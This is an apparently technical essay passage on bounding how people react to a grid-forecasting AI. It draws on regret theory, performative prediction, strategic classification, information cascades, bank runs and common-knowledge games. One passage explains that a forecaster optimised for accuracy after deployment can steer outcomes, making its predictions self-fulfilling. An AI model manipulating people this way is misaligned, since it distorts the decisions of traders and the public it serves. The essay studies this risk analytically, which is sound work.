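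*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) studies a player who chooses one action per round and sees only the resulting loss, a number between 0 and 1. An adaptive adversary can make that loss depend on all the player's actions so far. Let Xₜ be the player's action in round t, fₜ the rule that sets the loss, and E the average over the player's random choices. The two definitions below compare the player with the best single action y over T rounds.

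ordinary regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)]

policy regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret changes only the current action to y and leaves the history unchanged, so the adversary still reacts to what the player actually did. Policy regret replaces the whole history, so the adversary reacts to y as well. The two are equal if the adversary is oblivious, meaning that the loss in each round depends only on that round's action. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

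Their main example has only two actions. Suppose the grid AI can publish either a detailed forecast or a summary each morning. The first detailed forecast would show a saboteur how to attack the grid. If the AI publishes it on day one, the loss is 1 on every later day, whatever the AI does afterward. If it starts with the summary, the loss is always 0.

After a bad first day, switching to the summary makes no difference, so ordinary regret is zero and the AI appears to have performed perfectly. But publishing the summary every day would have led to no loss at all. If the AI chooses the detailed forecast on day one with probability p, its policy regret over T days is p(T − 1), or about 182 over a year when p is one half.

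Arora and colleagues use this construction to prove that for every player there is an adaptive adversary who makes policy regret grow linearly with T. The theorem still applies to a player who always starts with the summary, because a different adversary could punish that choice. For instance, traders might take a first summary as proof that the AI is hiding a shortage, and never trust it again. When there are two actions, any player chooses one of them first with probability at least one half, and the adversary can punish that one.

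The theorem limits what an AI can learn by trial and error. Engineers can still work out beforehand that some details are too dangerous to publish. The theorem also doesn't undermine H-infinity control, which guarantees a limit on the damage without comparing the result to how another policy would have fared.

The positive result requires the adversary to have limited memory. If her reaction depends only on the player's current action and the previous m actions, the player can repeat each action for a batch of more than m rounds. After the first m rounds of a batch, she reacts as if the player had always used that action, so the batch's average loss is a fair measure of the action. With a fixed number of actions, Arora and colleagues obtain policy regret that grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds.

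This can still take a long time to become useful. For two actions, one decision a day and a memory of seven days, their formula limits the average daily policy regret to less than 1 only after more than 13 years. Until then the limit is uninformative, because the loss never exceeds 1. If the engineers know the length of the memory and choose the batches to suit it, the limit from the same theorem falls below 1 after about 17 months. Arora and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could improve on their bounds. The seven-day memory limit also doesn't apply to a saboteur who saves a copy of the forecast.

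### Disturbances in online control

Online control applies regret to systems with a physical state. In *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019) call H-infinity methods "overly pessimistic" and propose a controller that adjusts to disturbances as they occur. The system is linear and known, and the disturbance wₜ can take any value of size at most W at each step. After each step, the controller calculates wₜ by comparing the new state with the one it predicted. It bases its next action partly on a weighted sum of recent disturbances and keeps adjusting the weights.

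Agarwal and colleagues prove that its regret relative to the best controller in a class of stable linear controllers grows roughly as the square root of T. Running the system 100 times as long therefore cuts the average regret per step to about a tenth, apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound also grows with W², so a generous limit on people's reactions weakens the guarantee here too. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) reduced the growth to a logarithm of T, but left open whether even square-root growth was possible with adversarial disturbances in an unknown system.

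The comparison accounts for the different states a different controller would have led to, but it replays the same disturbances. That is reasonable for wind, but a trader facing a different controller would have traded differently, so low regret doesn't show that the AI chose a good policy for dealing with her.

Chen and colleagues, whose model includes a reaction operator, guarantee a gain instead of low regret. The assumptions compare as follows.

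| Approach | What the disturbance may depend on | Limit on the disturbance | What the theorem guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H-infinity control | Everything so far, including the controller's rule | Total energy, if the engineers want a number | Damage of at most γ times the disturbance |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Nothing that a different controller would have changed | At most W at each step | Cost close to that of the best linear controller |
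| Arora and colleagues, bounded memory | The current action and the last m | Loss between 0 and 1 | Average loss close to that of the best single action |
| Chen and colleagues | All past states | A fixed multiple of the states' energy, plus an outside disturbance | A finite gain |

Another approach is to learn the set of possible reactions. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) represents a belief as a convex set of probability distributions, from which an adversary may pick any member. The learner doesn't know the set at first. Regret compares the learner with someone who knows the set but not which member the adversary will pick, so calculating it doesn't require knowing how the adversary would have reacted to a different history.

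This works well if each action has a fixed set of possible consequences. But against the saboteur with the saved forecast, the sets for both the detailed forecast and the summary would have to include a loss of 1, because either can come after a bad first day. Even someone who knew both sets could not guarantee a loss below 1, and the AI could match that guarantee without learning anything.

Premise 3 can't rest on hostility, intelligence or knowledge of the AI's rule, because a worst-case bound already allows for all of these. It still holds as the claim that, for some reactions, engineers lack the evidence to show that the model includes every channel, or that a limit they measured under one policy will hold under the next. This is true of the operators who read the forecast all winter, but not of the 40 traders on the exchange, because software blocks their larger trades whatever the AI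 does.

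## Strategic responses to a system's decisions

The exchange's software makes it unnecessary to know how traders think. Most people who respond to an AI face no such software, so a bound on their response has to come from how they behave. Economists faced this problem with forecasts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy reliably, because a forecast with enough authority and reach would change what it predicted. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that a forecaster can account for this effect.

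Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount the dispute in their survey *Performative Prediction* and illustrate the answer with a graph of the outcome against the forecast. If the outcome always lies between 0 and 1 and depends continuously on the forecast, the curve must meet the diagonal at some point, where the outcome equals the forecast.

Besides knowing that such a forecast exists, the grid's engineers need to know whether the AI will reach it and how much power traders will buy in the meantime.

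### Retraining as a feedback loop

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), whose paper *Performative Prediction* founded the field and lent the survey its title, study a developer who keeps retraining a model on data that the model's own predictions have changed. A list of numbers θ, the parameters, determines the model. Deploying it leads to a population D(θ), which is a probability distribution over people's data. D is this field's version of the reaction operator. The main assumption about it is

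W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair of models θ and θ′. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the members of one population to turn it into the other. The number ε is the sensitivity. It is an incremental gain, because it limits the change in the population per unit change in the model.

The Wasserstein distance suits a grid fairly well because the grid's balance depends on totals. If a new forecast shifts the distribution of 1,000 traders' purchases by a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.2 megawatts, their total purchases change by at most 200 megawatts. But one trader could account for the whole 200 megawatts, which would matter if she were connected to a weak line.

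In each round, the developer picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the current data. Two properties of the loss determine how far this moves the model. The first, β, limits how much the loss's slope with respect to the parameters changes when a data point moves by one unit. The second, γ, is the loss's minimum curvature, so the slope is at least γd at distance d from the best parameters.

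Suppose the population shifts by a distance W. At the old best parameters the slope was zero, and now it is at most βW. The new best parameters can therefore be at most βW/γ away. Since W is at most ε times the change in the model that caused the shift,

change in the next model ≤ (εβ/γ) × change in the current model

Here β/γ is the incremental gain of retraining and ε is the incremental gain of the population, so εβ/γ is a loop gain. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if this loop gain is below one, retraining converges to a single stable point, a model that is already the best one for the data that results from using it. This is the incremental small-gain condition, with a population in the loop instead of a machine.

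A one-dimensional case shows what the condition does. Suppose the AI forecasts how many extra megawatts traders will buy each week. They buy 10 if the forecast is zero, and ε more for each megawatt in the forecast. Every week the AI takes last week's purchases as its new forecast:

next forecast = 10 + ε × last forecast

With squared error as the loss, β equals γ and the loop gain is ε, so the forecasts build up as the total error did in the earlier loops. They settle at 20 megawatts if ε is 0.5 and at 100 if it is 0.9, though they take 44 weeks to get within a megawatt of 100. If ε is 1, the forecast rises by 10 megawatts every week and never settles. If ε is 1.1, a forecast of −100 megawatts would come true, but retraining moves the forecast away from that value.

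Perdomo and colleagues use the same example, with 1 in place of 10, to prove that the condition on ε cannot be loosened. They also show that retraining can fail for any positive ε if the loss has no curvature. If the loss is linear in the parameters, the best model is always at one extreme or the other, and a tiny shift in the data can move it from one to the other. In this case γ is zero, so the gain β/γ is infinite. The engineers choose the loss, so they can lower this gain by penalizing large parameters, but the model will then fit the data less closely.

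A model can settle even when the theorem's condition isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues used real data on 18,357 people to simulate loan applicants who adjust three of the ten features that a bank sees. When the bank improved its model by one small step per round, none of the response strengths they tried satisfied the condition, yet the model still settled when responses were weak. The responses came from a formula, so the simulation doesn't measure how strongly real applicants respond to a change in the model.

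### Stable forecasts that exaggerate or do harm

A loop that converges can still violate the grid's specification, as the earlier one with a gain of 0.9 did. A stable forecast also doesn't always have the smallest expected error. Suppose that on a certain kind of morning, a price spike has a 60% chance if the AI forecasts 50%, and each point above 50 in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the true chance because traders rush to buy. The stable forecast is 62.5%, which equals the true chance. But a forecast of 66.7% has a lower expected squared error, even though the true chance is then only 63.3%. The higher forecast makes spikes more common and so easier to predict, which outweighs the inaccuracy.

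These numbers come from Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the general phenomenon steering, as opposed to learning. Optimising a forecaster for its accuracy after deployment can therefore favour manipulation, even if nobody asked for it. Low sensitivity limits this effect. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the most accurate one differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data.

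### Cut-offs and jumps

The sensitivity condition also rules out abrupt responses. Suppose a shortage always occurs without extra reserves and never occurs with them, and the grid's operators order them whenever the AI puts the chance of a shortage at 50% or more. No forecast is then stable, and retraining alternates between forecasts of 0% and 100% that are wrong every time.

Jumps like this are common in models of strategic classification. Hardt and three co-authors introduced the standard form of these models in 2016. In it, a firm announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person knows the rule and changes her data if acceptance is worth more to her than the effort or expense of the change. Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, so their theorem applies whenever the population's sensitivity is low enough.

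Suppose the grid AI gives a reserve contract to every battery whose owner reports at least 5 megawatts of spare capacity. The contract is worth $10,000, and overstating capacity costs $10,000 per megawatt, so no owner overstates by more than 1 megawatt. The true spare capacities of the 1,000 batteries are spread evenly between 0 and 10 megawatts. The 100 owners with between 4 and 5 megawatts all report exactly 5.

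Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt found in 2021 that such models produce sharp discontinuities in the response to a rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that these often don't occur in reality. In the battery example, an individual owner's report does jump. If she has 4.05 megawatts, she reports 5.05 when the cut-off is 5.05 but 4.05 at any higher cut-off, so her incremental gain is infinite.

Whether the distribution of reports jumps when the cut-off changes depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. If the cut-off rises by a small amount δ, the 10% of owners who overstate their capacity raise their reports by δ, which adds 0.1δ to the average movement. A share of 0.1δ of all owners no longer finds it worthwhile to meet the new cut-off and lowers its reports by 1 megawatt, which adds another 0.1δ. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is therefore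 about 0.2δ, so the sensitivity is about 0.2 and the distribution does not jump.

Total variation distance, by contrast, ignores how far apart values are. It is the largest difference between the shares of two populations that fall in any one range of values. If the cut-off moves from 5 to 5.01 megawatts, the share of owners who report exactly 5 falls from 10% to practically zero. The distance is therefore about 10%, and it stays there however small the change in the cut-off is.

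Even in Wasserstein distance, the population changes smoothly only because the batteries differ. If 300 of them each had exactly 4.05 megawatts to spare, their owners would all give up as the cut-off passed 5.05, and the AI's estimate of available reserves would fall by 300 megawatts at once. Many economic models assume a single representative agent, which here would mean treating all the batteries as identical.

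Jagadeesan and her co-authors proposed a model with noisy responses instead. Suppose each owner misjudges the cut-off by a random amount of up to half a megawatt. The owners then no longer all report the same figure or give up at the same moment. Raising the cut-off by 0.01 changes the population by about 0.2% in total variation, compared with 10% without the noise, and halving the rise halves the effect. Noise of this kind is plausible, but the response is smooth only because the owners don't know the exact cut-off. The AI could remove the noise by publishing the cut-off, and so could a consultant who worked it out and sold it.

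The standard model has other awkward consequences. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that stable points disappear if any positive fraction of people don't respond strategically, and that the most accurate rules impose the greatest burden on the people they judge. The grid AI could make its selection perfectly accurate by raising the cut-off to 6, since only owners with at least 5 megawatts could afford to reach it. But an owner with 5.5 megawatts would then have to exaggerate to get a contract she deserves.

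### The distance a theorem needs

The engineers can't simply pick the distance in which people look least responsive, because each theorem works only with certain distances. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses the Wasserstein distance, but it also requires a loss that is strongly convex in the parameters, which neural networks rarely have.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, require the loss to be curved only in the predictions, as squared error and other common losses are. They also measure a change in the model by the change in its predictions, which makes sense because people respond to a network's predictions, and two networks with quite different parameters can make identical ones.

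The price is a stricter distance between populations, the chi-squared divergence. It squares the difference between two populations' probabilities for each kind of case, divides by one of the probabilities and adds up the results. If the population in the denominator contains no cases of some kind and the other does, the divergence is infinite. Retraining converges if

√(Cε) × M/γ < 1

where ε is now the sensitivity in this divergence, M is the loss's steepest slope, γ is its curvature in the predictions, and C limits, roughly, how much rarer any kind of case can become once people respond.

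Mofakhami and colleagues show that the Wasserstein distance can't replace the chi-squared divergence here. They construct populations with arbitrarily low Wasserstein sensitivity that satisfy their other assumptions, but for which retraining alternates between the same two models forever.

The battery owners' Wasserstein sensitivity is 0.2, but their chi-squared sensitivity is infinite because a tenth of them report a figure that almost nobody reports after the cut-off moves. The theorem for neural networks therefore doesn't cover them unless noise spreads out their reports.

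Mofakhami and colleagues give an example that satisfies their assumptions, in which rejected applicants try again with altered data. The system rejects every applicant with a probability of at least δ, and the guarantee for neural networks requires δ to be above about 0.67. In simulations with credit data, retraining behaved as the theorem predicts when δ was 0.7 and 0.9. But few banks would use a system that rejects even its best applicants about two-thirds of the time, so the guarantee covers little of practical interest in this example.

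*Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) drops the curvature requirement altogether. It analyses a model that takes a small training step after each new piece of data. The analysis requires a smooth loss and a finite sensitivity, in either Wasserstein or total variation distance, but ε doesn't have to be below a threshold.

Their result is correspondingly weaker. On average, training approaches a condition in which small adjustments to the model would barely improve it on the current data, with a remaining error proportional to ε. Taking several training steps before deploying each new model reduces that error. The result doesn't establish that the model stops changing or that the population reaches any particular state, whereas the grid's certificate would need a limit on the population's response.

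### Measuring how much a system can steer people

All these theorems take ε as given, but it is difficult to estimate. When the weather turns cold, the AI forecasts higher demand and traders buy more power, but they might have bought it without the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that data can separate the forecast's effect from the weather's if the predictions contain suitable random variation. If the forecast is a continuous function of the same facts every time, the existing guarantees do not apply. The grid's engineers might therefore have to add small random errors to the forecast and record them, even though the forecast is safety-critical.

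Another approach measures influence directly. The performative power of a firm is

P = the largest value, over the firm's possible actions f, of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] over all participants u

where z(u) is a participant's data as things stand, z_f(u) is what it would be if the firm took action f, and E averages over chance. The investigator chooses the distance. The definition covers clicks or purchases as easily as beliefs, provided that someone can measure them, and it doesn't require any theory of why people respond. It comes close to being a norm of influence.

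Mendler-Dünner and colleagues applied it to online search in 2024, using a browser extension to run a randomised experiment on how a result's position affects clicks. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, consistently ranking the top result lower could distort its traffic by as much as 66%.

The survey uses this to estimate how much of a price-comparison site's traffic Google can influence. Suppose Google sends 80% of the visitors who reach the site through search engines, and 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. With a slightly smaller average effect for the two positions, Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. The 80% and 70% are assumed, so the 30% illustrates the method more than it measures Google's power.

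The engineers need an upper limit on P for a certificate, and P is a maximum over everything the firm could do. An experiment tries one action at a time, so any effect it measures is a lower limit on P, and trying more actions can only raise that limit. The search experiment is good evidence that ranking has a large influence on people, but no experiment of this type could have shown that the influence was small.

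The step from individuals to a population also assumes that one user's clicks don't affect another's. That assumption is reasonable for searches over a short period but doubtful for traders, who watch one another.

### When the policy changes

A known sensitivity would be valuable because it connects decisions that the AI has made to ones that it hasn't. With L again as the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data, the expected loss after switching from model θ to an untried model θ′ is at most

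(average loss of θ′ on data collected under θ) + Lε‖θ′ − θ‖

An engineer can calculate the first term before deployment, and the second covers whatever people may do in response. A certificate needs this kind of statement. But ε has to hold between the old model and the untried one, and the evidence for it comes from models already tried.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised this objection to the way governments used economic models. He argued that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so a relationship that economists estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

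The grid could run into the same problem. Suppose the AI rarely acts on its own forecasts, and the engineers correctly measure that traders buy 0.5 megawatts for each megawatt in the forecast. Because this response is low, the engineers let the AI buy reserves automatically whenever it forecasts a shortage. Traders notice and start buying ahead of it to resell at a higher price, and their response rises to 1.1 megawatts. The engineers' measurement was accurate, but the decision they based on it made the feedback loop unstable.

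The Lucas critique undermines the usual evidence for the sensitivity condition but doesn't refute the condition itself, because D(θ) already allows behaviour to depend on the policy. The critique also casts doubt on one of the framework's simplifying assumptions, that deploying the same model always leads to the same population. Traders who have profited from automatic purchases may keep watching for them after the engineers return to the old policy. Some of the extensions that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list do include such history, including one that models the loss of trust after inaccurate predictions.

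In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) allow for error in the estimated response. They place an uncertainty set of possible populations around the estimated one and retrain against the worst population in that set. They prove that this retraining also converges, and in simulated strategic classification it converged faster than ordinary retraining and did better on new data. Of the work on performative prediction discussed here, this is the closest to robust control. But they still assume a bound on sensitivity, and someone has to choose the size of the uncertainty set.

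Lucas proposed modeling what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's goals and the costs they face. Best-response models follow this advice, but they also produce discontinuities. As with the threshold trader, these discontinuities alone don't rule out a certificate.

The battery owners show how such a bound could work. Wherever the AI sets the cut-off, no owner overstates her capacity by more than 1 megawatt, because a larger overstatement would cost her more than the contract is worth. At most about 100 owners are close enough to the cut-off for overstating to be worthwhile, and they overstate by half a megawatt on average, so the AI never counts on more than about 50 megawatts that don't exist. The bound holds even if individual reports jump and the owners learn the rule perfectly. Premise 3 is therefore false of a strategic response like this one, where the engineers know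 what people would gain by responding and what it would cost them.

The bound depends on the payment. If the AI doubled it to attract more batteries, owners could overstate by up to 2 megawatts without losing money. About 200 of them would do so, by 1 megawatt on average, and the missing 200 megawatts would use up the slack on the grid. The engineers would have to cap the payment as part of the certificate. They would also have to look for owners with other interests, such as one who also runs a gas plant and earns more from a shortage than from the battery contract.

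## Reactions that spread through many people

The bound on the battery owners adds up each owner's response to the AI but leaves out their responses to one another. When people watch each other, one person's reaction becomes the next person's input, so a limit on each person's response may put no useful limit on the total.

Suppose every trader on the grid buys 0.001 megawatts for each megawatt by which the forecast overstates demand, and another 0.001 for each megawatt that the other traders buy. If n traders each end up buying x megawatts per megawatt of error, then

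x = 0.001 + 0.001(n − 1)x

With 101 traders, total purchases come to 0.11 megawatts per megawatt of error. They rise to 1 megawatt with 501 traders and 9 megawatts with 901. At 1,001 traders, the loop gain among them reaches one and purchases have no limit, although no individual has become more responsive. A bound on individual gains therefore also requires a bound on the number of people, or gains that shrink as the market grows.

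These traders respond to how much others buy. People can have an even larger effect on each other when they treat decisions as evidence.

### Information cascades

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants. Restaurant A is a slight favourite, with a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Suppose 99 hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first. She goes to A. The second person's hint cancels hers, so he goes by the initial odds and picks A too. He would have picked A whatever his hint was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position as he was. The same is true of everyone who follows, and all 100 people end up at A.

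In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculate how often this happens when the two options start out equal. Suppose traders on the grid decide one after another whether to buy one extra megawatt ahead of a possible shortage. The chance of a shortage is 50%, and a trader who buys gains as much if it comes as she loses if it doesn't. Each trader has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and she can see earlier traders' decisions but not their hints. If she is indifferent, she tosses a coin.

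The first trader follows her hint. Suppose she buys. If the second trader's hint also points to a shortage, he buys too, and if it doesn't, the two hints cancel and he tosses a coin. When both have bought, the third trader knows that the first hint pointed to a shortage and that the second probably did. A contrary hint of her own can't outweigh that, so she buys regardless. Her purchase reveals nothing about her hint, so the fourth trader faces the same choice and everyone from then on buys too, a pattern called an information cascade. If the first two traders both decline to buy, everyone after them declines as well, and if they disagree, the third is in the same position as the first.

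If hints are right with probability p, the first two traders disagree with probability p(1 − p), which is 21% here. So a cascade has begun after two traders 79% of the time, and after ten traders in all but about 4 cases in 10,000. The probability that it is eventually the wrong cascade is

(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)) = (0.3 × 1.3) / (2 × 0.79) ≈ 24.7%

Watching the others barely helps a trader, who would be wrong 30% of the time if she ignored them. But if 100 traders pooled their hints and went with the majority, they would be wrong in fewer than 2 of 100,000 cases.

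Suppose that a shortage is coming and that the first trader takes her hint from the AI's forecast. The market reaches the correct cascade 96% of the time if the hint is right and 26% of the time if it is wrong. The hint therefore changes each later trader's chance of buying by about 70 percentage points. Expected purchases change by about 70 megawatts with 100 traders and about 700 with 1,000. In the worst case, where the second trader's coin falls the wrong way, the hint changes every decision in the market.

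Most of this effect arises because traders see decisions without the reasons for them. If they could see all earlier hints, changing the first one would alter only about 4.3 decisions on average, however many traders followed, because later hints would soon outweigh it. But this bound requires traders to reveal what they know, and they make money by keeping it to themselves.

Some evidence suggests that professionals behave like the traders in the model. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites field experiments in which financial professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information.

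### How easily a cascade breaks

A cascade rests on very little evidence. After the first two purchases, an observer should put the chance of a shortage at about 75%, and a thousand further purchases shouldn't change that figure. If someone then publishes a contrary hint as reliable as one trader's, the figure drops to about 57%, and the next trader goes back to using her own hint. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public hint slightly weaker than a private one can also break a cascade.

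They also calculate how much public information helps. When private hints are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade. An average of one public hint per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. If public hints keep coming, everyone eventually settles on the right choice.

This makes a market more accurate, but it doesn't help the grid's engineers bound the market's reaction. If a weak public message can break a cascade of a thousand traders, the AI can move all of them at any time, without having to reach the first one. Sometimes a crowd can reverse without any message. In an example from the later survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, there is a 5% chance that the right choice has changed. That possibility is enough to make the next person rely on her own information, and the crowd reverses its behaviour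 more than 9% of the time.

Another reply is that the model gives people too few options. Traders can buy any number of megawatts, and the amount they buy can reveal how strong their hint was. According to the survey, cascades don't occur if every small change in a person's information changes what she does. Even a few more options can help, but when hints are weak it takes many more. When hints are right 51% of the time, going from 3 options to 49 doesn't improve the outcome.

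Stronger private signals can also help people learn the truth from one another's decisions. Smith and Sørensen showed in 2000 that people eventually learn it if and only if these signals are unbounded, meaning that someone occasionally receives an arbitrarily strong one. That person then goes against the crowd, and others notice. *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (2012) finds that bounded signals are enough in a model where people act repeatedly and can learn from each other in both directions.

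But people may take a very long time to stop making mistakes. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, study hints that follow a normal distribution, so very strong ones are possible but extremely rare. The evidence in people's decisions then grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of decisions. If the sign of a hint is right 70% of the time, a million observed decisions carry about as much evidence as ten or eleven pooled hints. Everyone stops making mistakes at some point, but the expected time until then is infinite. It is finite for other distributions in which strong hints are common enough.

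The engineers couldn't test which case they were in because, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in the survey, no data can distinguish extremely rare, highly informative signals from signals that never occur. A certificate that relied on such signals to rule out permanent mistakes would therefore rest on an untestable assumption.

### Bank runs and sunspots

Traders in a cascade copy each other because they are trying to learn a fact about the world. In a bank run, people's decisions also change how much everyone else stands to gain or lose.

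*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explains why a healthy bank can fail. Suppose 100 people each deposit $100, and the bank invests the money in a project that returns $150 per $100 if it runs to completion but only the original $100 if stopped early. Anyone may withdraw $110 early. If only the 25 people who need cash do so, the bank pays out $2,750 and the remaining $7,250 grows to $10,875, or $145 for each of the other 75, who are better off waiting.

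If everyone tries to withdraw early, however, the bank runs out of money after about 91 people, and anyone who waited gets nothing. With these numbers, a depositor who expects more than about 73% of depositors to withdraw early is better off withdrawing too.

Both outcomes are equilibria, and the bank's assets are the same in each. Which one occurs depends on what depositors expect each other to do. Diamond and Dybvig write that the shift in expectations behind a run "could depend on almost anything".

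Economists call a signal with no bearing on anyone's resources, tastes or technology a sunspot. *Do Sunspots Matter?* (Cass and Shell, 1983) shows that such a signal can affect the economy even when everyone is rational and agrees on its probability. This can happen if some people arrive only after the signal has appeared, too late to insure against it. The signal has no effect if everyone can trade in all markets, including one for that insurance. Even when sunspots can matter, they need not, because there is always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores them. The conditions vary between models. In *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots* (1987), which analyses a simple economy over a finite period, sunspots matter only if people observe them differently.

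Suppose the grid's traders come to believe that others will hoard reserves whenever the forecast opens with the word "brisk". Each trader then has a reason to hoard too, since reserves will be expensive by the afternoon. The word carries no information about the weather or the power plants, so its size is zero if the engineers measure a message by the payoff-relevant facts in it. Its effect could still be hundreds of megawatts. No finite gain can account for that effect, because any multiple of zero is zero, so the offset must cover the whole difference between the equilibrium with hoarding and the one without.

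A small offset is enough for a certificate, and Diamond and Dybvig's remedies make the offset small. In their simplest case, the bank knows that 25 people will need cash, so it can promise to suspend withdrawals after the 25th. The others then know that their $145 is safe and have no reason to run, whatever they read in the morning. When the number who will need cash is uncertain, suspension no longer achieves the best outcome, but government deposit insurance can.

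The equivalent on the grid is a cap on the traders' total purchases. The earlier cap of 5 megawatts per trader kept 40 traders within the 200 megawatts of slack, but it would allow 1,000 traders to move 5,000 megawatts. A collective cap of 200 megawatts works for any number of traders, and for cascades as well as runs.

*Sentiments and Aggregate Demand Fluctuations* notes that some "global games", where people have slightly different private information about the underlying conditions, may have only one equilibrium. But in the best-known examples, that equilibrium still changes abruptly when conditions cross a threshold, so a small input near the threshold can have a large effect.

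### Almost common knowledge

The word "brisk" has size zero only because the engineers measured its bearing on payoffs. They could instead measure how much it changes people's beliefs, including their beliefs about what others believe. A word that everyone takes as a signal to hoard would then have a positive size. Game theorists have studied whether any such measure can make behaviour continuous, so that small changes in beliefs lead only to small changes in what people do.

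Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, shows why this is difficult. His example can be adapted to the grid. Two people each own a backup plant. On a cold day, each earns $10,000 if both plants start. An owner who starts her plant alone, or on a mild day, loses $20,000, and keeping it off costs nothing. She should therefore start it only if she thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the day is cold and the other owner will start.

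One day in ten is cold. On those days, the AI tells the first owner that it is cold, and her computer automatically emails the second owner's computer. That computer confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. The computers send an average of 100 emails on a cold day, and each owner can see how many hers has sent.

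Rational owners never start their plants. If the second owner has received no email, the day is almost certainly mild, so she stays off. If the first owner knows it is cold but has received no confirmation, either her email or the confirmation got lost. The email is slightly more likely to be the one lost, at 50.25%, because a confirmation can get lost only if the email arrived. She therefore gives the other plant less than a 50% chance of starting, and stays off. If the second owner has received one email but no reply to her confirmation, she thinks by the same reasoning that the first owner probably never got the confirmation and will stay off, so she does too. This argument extends to any number of emails.

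If the cold were common knowledge, meaning that both owners knew it, both knew that both knew it, and so on, then starting both plants would be an equilibrium. After 100 emails, the owners have about 100 of these levels of knowledge, yet they behave as if no email had arrived. Rubinstein found this paradoxical because it is hard to believe that real people would stay off after so many confirmations. Real plant owners may well stop reasoning after two or three levels. The engineers would then need psychological evidence about where people stop, which the game doesn't include.

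### Distances between beliefs

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) generalise the problem in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. An action is rationalizable if a rational person could choose it while believing that others are rational, that they believe the same of her, and so on. The theorem assumes that every action would clearly be the best in some circumstance, however unlikely. For any set of beliefs and any action that is rationalizable under them, there is then a second set of beliefs under which that action is the *only* rationalizable one. The second set can be as close as one likes to the first, through any finite number of levels of belief about others' beliefs.

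When both owners know that the day is cold, and both know that they both know it, starting and staying off are both rationalizable. By the theorem, a tiny change at a very high level of their beliefs about each other's beliefs could make either one the only rationalizable choice. The engineers could ask the owners a thousand questions about what each thinks the other thinks and still not know what the owners will do.

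Behaviour is continuous under a different measure of distance between beliefs, which Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006) construct in *Topologies on Types*. For each action in every possible game with bounded payoffs, they find the smallest expected loss that a person with given beliefs would have to tolerate for the action to become rationalizable. Two sets of beliefs are close if these losses are similar across all the games.

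This distance correctly separates the cases in the email example. If the cold is common knowledge, an owner can start her plant without tolerating any loss. After the emails, she gives the other plant at most a 49.75% chance of starting, so she would have to tolerate an expected loss of about $5,075. That loss is the same after one email as after 100, so by this measure the extra emails bring the owners no closer to common knowledge.

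This distance is hard for the engineers to use, though, because it is defined by what people would do in every possible game, including the reaction the engineers wanted to predict. Closeness also requires agreement about beliefs at every level, while a survey or an experiment can measure only a few levels. So some metrics do make strategic behaviour continuous, but they are of little use for a bound that someone has to check.

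A worst-case guarantee can avoid the problem by not predicting which action people will choose. A small change in beliefs can eliminate rationalizable actions but can't add new ones. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a prediction is robust when it holds for *every* rationalizable action. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of nondeterministic modelling for human behaviour. If both backup plants produce 80 megawatts each, the engineers can allow for neither starting without knowing anything about emails, because the missing 160 megawatts fit within the slack of 200. With three such plants the shortfall would be 240 megawatts and the certificate would fail, so this bound also depends on how many people are involved.

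Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, help more with the unmeasurable levels. They replace knowledge with belief held with probability at least p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone assigns it a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. When p is close to one, people can do almost as well as they could with common knowledge.

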